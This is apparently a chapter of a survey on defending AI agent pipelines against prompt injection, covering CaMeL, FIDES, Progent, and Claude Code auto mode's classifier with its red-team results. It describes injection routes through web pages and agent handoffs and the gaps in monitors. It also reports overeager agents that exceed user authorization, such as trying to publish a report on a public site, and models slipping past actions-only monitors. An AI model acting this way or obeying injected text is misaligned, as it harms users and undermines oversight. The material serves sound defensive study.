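The simplest limit is to give each model only the tools and credentials its job requires. The insurer's retrieval model needs access to the web but not to the payment service. If the dishonest garage's page told it to transfer money, it would be unable to. This limit also makes other rules easier to apply. Koch notes that a list of approved vendors is far easier to enforce when the purchasing agent can reach only purchasing tools.

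Developers can also limit which tools an agent can use for each task. In AgentDojo's tool filter defense, a model reads the user's request before the run and chooses the tools the agent will need, and the software disables the rest. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares this defense with an injection classifier, using recorded GPT-4o runs on 76 tasks. The classifier cut attack success to 7.9%, but the agent completed only 42.1% of tasks when not under attack. The tool filter cut attack success to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks when not under attack, about the same as the 67.1% with no defense.

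Removing tools doesn't help when the attack needs the same tool as the task. The payment model has to hold the payment credential, and it may pay a false amount it receives from an earlier model. Limiting each agent's tools also didn't reduce attacks between agents in Paul and Nandy's pipeline.

### Planning before reading

A developer can also stop untrusted text from choosing the pipeline's next step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that do this to varying degrees.

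| Design | How it works | What a hostile web page could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the model, which never reads the page |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any tool result | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a number | Falsify the answer for that document |
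| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Falsify the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Falsify the values in the program |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Plant false content, since this design targets injections in the user's prompt |

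In the dual-LLM design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, the insurer's planning model receives the instruction to settle the claim and decides to fetch the garage's page. The software stores the page under a label such as PAGE1, and the planning model sees only the label. It asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to find the repair price in PAGE1. The software stores the answer as PRICE1, and the planning model orders a payment of PRICE1 without reading the number. Ordinary code replaces the label with the real value when it calls the payment tool.

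Hidden text on the page can no longer make the pipeline email customer files to a stranger, because the planning model never reads it. But the text can still set PRICE1 to €4,800. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating the two models does not by itself protect the data that passes between the steps.

Map-reduce can lessen that problem if several sources are available. If the insurer had twenty garages' prices for the same repair, a separate model could read each page and return one number, and ordinary code could take the median. One dishonest garage could then shift the result only slightly. The insurer could cap the payment at that figure, but comparing garages would not help check a statement that only one of them makes, such as that the repair was pre-approved.

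The claim form needs the same treatment as the web page. These designs generally trust the user's instructions, but here the users are claimants the insurer doesn't know. The planning model should therefore take its instructions from the insurer and treat the form as data.

### Following each value to the payment

Some systems also record where each value came from and check that record before a tool runs. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which combines this idea with the dual-LLM design. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how it works. In the claims pipeline, the steps would be:

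1. The planning model reads the insurer's instruction and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the page, extracts the price, calculates the amount owed and orders the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The quarantined model extracts the price from the page, and the interpreter tags the price with its source (the garage's website) and the people allowed to read it.
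4. When the program calculates the amount owed from the price, the interpreter carries the tags over to the result.
5. Before the payment tool runs, the interpreter compares the tags with the insurer's policy.

The policy could require that a payment's approval come from the insurer's own records. The garage's claim of pre-approval would then fail the check at point 7, however convincing its wording, because it would still be tagged as coming from the website. This check can catch the false claim without judging whether it is true.

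Microsoft's FIDES uses similar tags, but its planning model works one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rules for combining tags. If the software computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, then

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), and

writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*).

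Suppose only the claims and medical teams can read an injury report, and only the claims team and the garage can read an invoice. Only the claims team can then read a summary of both, so the software would block it from being sent to the garage. Anyone who could have altered either document could also have influenced the summary, so the summary counts as trusted only if both documents do.

FIDES hides a tool result from the planning model only if the result is less trusted or more confidential than what is already in the model's context. If the planning model needs information from a hidden text, it can query a quarantined model, which must answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A policy may accept the answer because one bit is too little to carry an instruction, but the answer can still be false. If the question is "Is this repair pre-approved?", the dishonest garage needs only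 a false "yes". The insurer should accept restricted answers only to questions that a stranger may safely answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted successful injections by hand because the benchmark scored some blocked or harmless actions as attacks. The last four columns show the share of tasks completed when no attack was present.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
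|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every injection, even on an ordinary agent that reads untrusted text directly. Hiding that text mainly helped the agent finish its work, because the checks block all consequential actions once an agent has read a single untrusted email.

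Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent with the same policy checks. But averaged over the four sets, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. A better model narrows the gap. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, completion in the travel set rose from 41% to 68%.

The security result also depends on how the researchers assigned the tags. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the tags covered every route in the benchmark's attacks. The insurer would have to decide which fields to distrust without knowing which ones attackers would use.

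### Guarantees that stop at a handoff

CaMeL protects a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that a pipeline is not safe even if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

In one demonstration, an orchestrator had one subagent that read a database and another that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database was to send the same data to an outside email address. Neither the database agent nor the orchestrator changed its plan, because their planning models never read the planted text. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and added a step to its plan to email the outside address.

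The same could happen to the insurer if an orchestrator pasted the retrieval model's findings into its instruction to a payment agent. The findings would lose their provenance, as they do when summarized, but here the loss would defeat a formal guarantee.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general result about systems with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data. If users can ask for any tool's result to go into the next agent's instructions, some request will let untrusted data shape an agent's plan. The proof does not show that every request is unsafe.

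Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff two channels. One carries instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other carries data, which keeps its tags and stays hidden from that model. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a value from a tool. At the handoff to the payment agent, "pay the garage the amount in AMOUNT1" would go through the first channel and the value of AMOUNT1 through the second.

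The researchers adapted AgentDojo for pipelines with an orchestrator and two to four subagents, then tried 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. About nine attacks got past the separate CaMeL agents, and all of them crossed a handoff disguised as instructions. Handoffs therefore caused few successful attacks in this benchmark, but the attacks were not designed to exploit them. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defense, so the test cannot measure how much either defense would help it.

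On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reduction was 13.4 points. The two-channel handoff reduced completion by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

Planning before reading caused most of the failures. A program can't respond to a result that its author did not anticipate. When a subagent couldn't find the requested data, it sometimes returned data for a nearby date or a different machine, and the parent agent's program treated it as the requested data. The insurer's program might likewise use the price of a different car's bumper, because its planning model never receives the answer.

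### Written rules on tool calls

A developer can also write rules about tool calls without tracking every value. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each call's tool name and arguments against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. For the insurer, one rule might allow a transfer only if the recipient is the garage named in the claim and the amount does not exceed the recorded estimate.

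Different tasks need different rules, so a language model drafts Progent's policy from the user's request and proposes changes during the run. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, then determines whether each change would allow any new tool calls. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, and those that add permissions need approval. If text on the garage's page led the drafting model to propose raising the payment limit, the solver would detect that the change adds permissions, and it would need approval.

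Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. It cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench, whose scoring Bhagwatkar and colleagues criticized. The software approved every policy expansion in these tests to imitate a careless user, so the low rates are due more to the quality of the drafted rules than to the approval step. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

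*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) presents a simpler system for agents on a developer's own computer. Its rules allow an action, deny it or ask the user. The system gave the expected answer for 13 of 14 test calls, taking 0.2 milliseconds on average. It should have asked the user about the remaining call, a command to delete a temporary folder, but a rule against deleting the whole disk blocked it because both paths begin with a slash. The test sent calls directly to the rule engine without an agent, so it shows that the engine follows its rules but not that the rules suit real work.

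In these systems, software outside the models applies the security team's central rules locally, at every tool call (points 3 and 7). Shi and colleagues tested a single shared policy on a pipeline with a coordinator and six subagents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They recommend separate policies for agents with very different permissions, which would suit the insurer's retrieval and payment models. Both shared and separate policies cover only actions that pass through the enforcement software, so the routes around tool-call checks that Toyoda and colleagues mapped remain open.

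### When the rule is wrong

Reliable enforcement makes the quality of the rules more important. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it cut the measured attack success rate from about 45% to zero on two models. But some injected payments to recipients the user had paid before still went through, and the benchmark did not count these as successful attacks. In the travel tasks, one attack created a calendar event because the software's rule was weaker than the written clause it was based on. In another attack, the agent sent the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy did not forbid this.

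Stricter rules interrupt more legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a rule that allowed payments only to known recipients. The rule blocked a legitimate first payment, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. The attack failed against both tested models even without the rule, so the rule had no security benefit in this small test of 20 cases. The insurer would face the same problem the first time a customer chose a new garage, but could refer that payment to a person for review instead of refusing it.

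A policy that tracks sources is no easier to get right. The garage sets its price on its web page, so a rule against paying any amount influenced by a website would block every claim. The insurer could instead let the page supply a price, cap that price with its own estimate, and require the approval to come from its own records, but the garage could still overcharge up to the cap.

### What the guarantees leave open

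Each guarantee covers a specific property. Progent's permissions cannot grow without approval, but the agent can still misuse the permissions it already has. Under CaMeL, untrusted text cannot add steps to a plan, but it can determine which planned branch the program takes. If the insurer's program includes a branch that skips the estimate for pre-approved repairs, text on the garage's page could make the program take that branch.

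FIDES prevents an agent from directly copying secrets to people who aren't allowed to read them, but it does not prevent an observer from inferring secrets from the agent's choices. For example, if the agent opens an injury clinic's website only when someone has been hurt, the clinic can learn about an injury from the visit alone.

The software may also fall short of the design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of information flow in agents, describes a gap in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks values. Suppose the program sets "hold payment" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the garage's page mentions a dispute. If the garage leaves out the dispute, the program never runs the line that changes the value, so the interpreter still tags "no" as trusted, even though that value depended on what the garage wrote. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL has the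 same flaw.

A safe action can also result from a poor decision. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked a banking agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because outsiders had written them. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The change broke no rule, and the benchmark counted it as a success.

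Tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text, such as paying the bill in a file or following the instructions in an email, are harder still. Costa and colleagues classified about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as needing the agent to look at data before choosing its actions, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. FIDES can handle some of these tasks with restricted answers, but not those where the document itself has to supply the plan.

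### Trust, utility and speed

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 published defenses and found that 34 could not, on their own, handle tasks that can't be planned from the user's request alone. They count FIDES and Progent among the seven that can, and CaMeL among those that cannot. They argue that common benchmarks hide this weakness because most of their tasks can be planned from the request alone, so a defense can score well even if it ignores everything in the agent's surroundings.

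Their own benchmark, AgentPI, contains tasks in which the agent must act on what it finds. They tested eight defenses on it with GPT-4o-mini, including Progent but not CaMeL or FIDES. Progent stopped almost all attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorized tool. None of the eight did well against attacks that changed an argument, falsified a condition or corrupted a calculation, because the agent was allowed to make the resulting tool call. The dishonest garage's €4,800 is an example of this kind of attack.

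The survey concludes that none of the eight defenses combines high trustworthiness (security and an explanation of each decision), high utility and low delay. Simple changes to the prompt took almost no extra time but gave little protection. An agent defended by Task Shield, which uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's task, took 3.1 times as long as an undefended agent, and one defended by MELON took 1.9 times as long. With Progent, the agent took 79% of the undefended time, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to tasks that Progent stopped early. The agent completed fewer than 30% of tasks with Progent, even without an attack.

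That figure contrasts sharply with Shi and colleagues' finding that Progent barely affects task completion. The two studies used different tasks and models, and GPT-4o-mini is small and dated. Approval settings could also matter, because Progent blocks any newly discovered step until something approves it. Together the results suggest that Progent works well when the user's request largely determines the plan, and that its effect on completion of other tasks depends heavily on who drafts and approves the rules.

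The main argument for keeping classifiers is that rules take a lot of work to write and are hard to write for open-ended tasks. CaMeL needs a full description of what each tool returns, because its planning model writes the program before seeing any results. FIDES needs tags on every data source. Wang and colleagues found that ten of the 41 defenses rely on users to state what they want to allow, and they question how willing and able users are to write good policies. Progent has a language model draft the policies, which saves labor but can turn the model's mistakes into rules. A classifier can check any page without a plan or a policy, though it offers no guarantee.

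The two approaches can also work together. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after an injection classifier has cleared it. This would allow more tasks, but any attack the classifier missed would gain the document's new privileges. They warn against relying too heavily on such detectors. The insurer could let a cleared page influence which documents the pipeline opens next, while still requiring its own records for every payment approval.

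The balance between fixed rules and classifiers depends on how varied the work is. The insurer settles thousands of similar claims, so a carefully written payment rule is worth the effort, and it can send unusual claims to a person. An assistant that receives a different kind of request every hour has no stable plan to protect. Its developer can still withhold dangerous credentials and require approval for payments, but will have to rely on classifiers for much of the rest.

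## How does one deployed product, Claude Code, place its checks?

Fixed rules are hard to write for coding agents because their work is so varied. An agent may edit a file, install a package and delete a cloud server within a few minutes. Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and people who face many of them stop paying close attention.

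In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview and made it the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

Auto mode is centralized in that Anthropic writes one policy, and distributed in that Claude Code applies it at many points in a session. The policy is a long prompt. Its fixed part tells the classifier how to work out what a command really does and what the user has authorized. A company can customize the rest, which covers the systems that count as its own, what to block and which exceptions to allow. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the online copies of the project that were set up when the session started.

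Anthropic tuned the classifier more for honest mistakes and "overeager" behavior than for attackers. An overeager agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

### The path of one action

Suppose one of the insurer's engineers asks Claude Code to fix a bug in the claims software, and the agent opens a web page about the error. Before the agent reads the page, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans it for attempts to hijack the agent. The probe also scans files, command output and replies from outside tools. If something looks suspicious, the probe adds a warning to distrust the text and return to what the user asked for. The text stays in place, so a false alarm loses no information, but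 a detected hijacking attempt still reaches the agent.

When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written to allow, forbid or require approval for particular actions. It then approves read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier. This avoids delaying routine work, and the user can review the edits later through version control.

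Users' exemptions can leave large gaps. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run automatically, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of those rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests.

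An exempt edit can also cause harm later. If the agent writes a harmful script, the classifier is supposed to judge the script's contents when the agent tries to run it. If the agent changes an automated build so that it would send a password to a new destination, the classifier checks the change when the agent commits or pushes it. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the trade-off in timing such checks. A monitor that intervenes as soon as a risky change appears will block too much, while one that waits for a few decisive steps has fewer chances to act.

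The remaining actions, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, go to the classifier. Its first step is a quick filter that reads the record and gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags the action, the classifier reads the same record again and reasons about it before deciding. One exception is Code Mode, in which the agent writes a program that calls tools. The classifier reads the program once before it runs and does not review its individual calls.

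When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If an automated run had no user to ask, Claude Code originally ended the run at that point. It now keeps the action blocked and lets the agent continue, which also gives a hijacked agent more attempts.

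Actions that need the classifier fail closed. If Anthropic's server reviews a session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action.

### Checks at both ends of a delegation

Claude Code can act as an orchestrator and delegate work to subagents. Each subagent's actions go through the same sequence of rules and checks. The classifier also runs when the orchestrator delegates a task and when the subagent reports back.

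The classifier checks delegation because it judges what is authorized by reading the user's messages, and in a subagent's conversation the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of those messages. Suppose the engineer asks only for a bug fix, but the orchestrator decides on its own to have a subagent delete old claims records. A classifier that read only the subagent's conversation would find an explicit order to delete them. At the handoff, the classifier can still compare that order with the engineer's request and block the delegation.

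A subagent with a harmless task may still read an injection while it works. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and final report before the orchestrator reads the report. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code delivers the report with a security warning at the top.

Anthropic does not explain why this check only warns, but blocking would achieve less here than at the start. The subagent has already acted, so withholding its report would not undo those actions, and a false alarm would discard all its work. The classifier will also check the orchestrator's next actions, but probably without seeing the suspicious report, because Claude Code removes tool results from the classifier's input. Much then depends on whether the orchestrator acts on the warning.

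This check also fails differently from the one on actions. If the classifier is unavailable when a subagent finishes, the orchestrator still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before relying on it.

Anthropic has since added a review of the messages that Claude Code's agents send one another during their work. Neither of Anthropic's two reports on auto mode gives separate measurements for the handoff checks or the probe. Their presence shows where Anthropic thinks checks are needed, but not how many attacks they stop.

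### What the classifier is allowed to read

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups such as file searches. Claude Code removes tool results because hostile text usually enters through them, and text that the classifier never reads cannot manipulate it directly. The classifier can often recognize a harmful tool call without seeing these results. For example, if a planted file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the tool call to send them looks wrong whatever prompted it.

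Claude Code also removes the agent's own explanations and reasoning from the classifier's input, because they might lead the classifier to allow an action by claiming, for example, that the user had implicitly approved it. In Anthropic's tests, a version of the classifier that read everything caught fewer overeager actions. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

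The restriction hides the source of a value from the classifier. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that ID in a search or invented it.

This would be a serious problem in the claims pipeline, where the only sign of trouble with the €4,800 payment is on the garage's web page. Anthropic's policy treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized. A classifier that applied this strictly would block every payment, because the pipeline is meant to work out the amount itself, but a looser one would let the dishonest garage be paid. The policy suits coding better because an engineer can often name the file or branch to change. For payments, source tags like CaMeL's could identify where an amount came from without exposing the classifier to the attacker's words.

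Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, much of which ordinary software looks up. Claude Code now checks whether a command would discard uncommitted work and whether code is about to go to a public or private destination. The classifier also reads the project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing instructions for the agent.

A check that leaves out the agent's reasoning can miss a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that recent models got past an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models did.

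A restriction the user states in conversation is also less durable than a rule. If the engineer says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the engineer lifts the restriction. But Claude Code summarizes long conversations, and the restriction can disappear if the summary omits it. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

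Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on synthetic attempts to send private data out.

| Test set | Measure | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

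The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged, and about 11% of the overeager ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent would force-push, which can overwrite earlier work. The classifier treated the request as approval, although the user never mentioned force-pushing. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt but found no version that gained more than it lost. Its current rules require the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch.

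With 52 actions, 17% is about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the quick filter on the same 52 actions, so 6.6% is probably too favorable. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in these tests, but the default is now Sonnet 5.

False alarms can still add up over a long session, but most cost only a retry.

### Compared with human reviewers

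Anthropic acknowledges that a 17% miss rate may be worse than careful human review, but few people review carefully. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

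A human check after auto mode would have added little. Auto mode let through 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had caught these commands at their overall rate, they would have caught about 16.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose company's data is at risk. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The published comparison does not include how often the testers or auto mode would have blocked harmless commands.

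Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because the sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

### Dangerous or merely unnecessary?

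Auto mode blocks actions that look dangerous or unauthorized, which is a looser standard than allowing only what the task needs. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. For each task, they generated unneeded tool calls, such as changing the wrong standing payment, and recorded which ones each defense would allow. They weighted the calls by potential harm, so an irreversible payment to a stranger counted 27 times as much as an unneeded read.

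The other defenses included Progent and CaMeL. AC4A enforces permissions that a model writes once per task, and Permission Assistant predicts whether the user would allow each call. The table shows results with Sonnet 5 making or preparing the decisions.

| Defense | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Legitimate calls refused | Drop in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8% | 5% | 11.3 points |
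| CaMeL | 9% | 32% | 21.6 points |
| Progent | 10% | 13% | 0 points |
| AC4A | 11% | 29% | 35.1 points |
| Auto mode | 30% | 1–3% | 3.4 points |

Auto mode left agents with by far the most unneeded power. A list of the tools each task requires, with no limits on how the agent uses them, would have allowed 36%. But auto mode blocked the fewest legitimate calls, and only Progent reduced task completion less. The last column is a rough comparison because the defenses did not all protect the same agent.

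These were office, banking and travel tasks, but Anthropic built auto mode for coding. The researchers also gave auto mode each call without the actions that would normally come before it. The result still matters to anyone who might reuse a coding agent's checks elsewhere, because a classifier that looks for deleted servers and leaked passwords can miss an unneeded payment that resembles routine work.

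### Attacks on auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the project. According to Anthropic, the share of all the attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

That average includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, but the improvement seems to extend to unfamiliar ones. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12%, it would have fallen to just under 8%.

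Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, against indirect prompt injections. Codex places its main check differently, at the boundary of a sandbox that limits what actions can reach. Most actions run inside the sandbox, and a separate agent called Auto-review judges the ones that need to go outside it. OpenAI reports that Auto-review approves 99.1% of those requests and catches 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

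Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts on each model in each mode.

| Agent | Attack success without a reviewer | Attack success with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own. An average success rate of 0.09% is two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The difference between two successes and none could easily be due to chance.

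The Codex results are better evidence that an added layer can help. Successful attacks fell from 137 to 42, although the sandbox, rather than the reviewer, may account for some of that drop. GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewer was still far more vulnerable than the Claude models without one, so an insurer choosing between the two products on this evidence would mainly be choosing between models.

The comparison is limited because the researchers used their own browser connection, which lacked safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into theirs. Anthropic also notes that the results could differ with the new version of Auto-review, which OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published them.

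Trajectory Labs also did not adapt the attacks to auto mode. It had optimized them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode does not guarantee safety, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.
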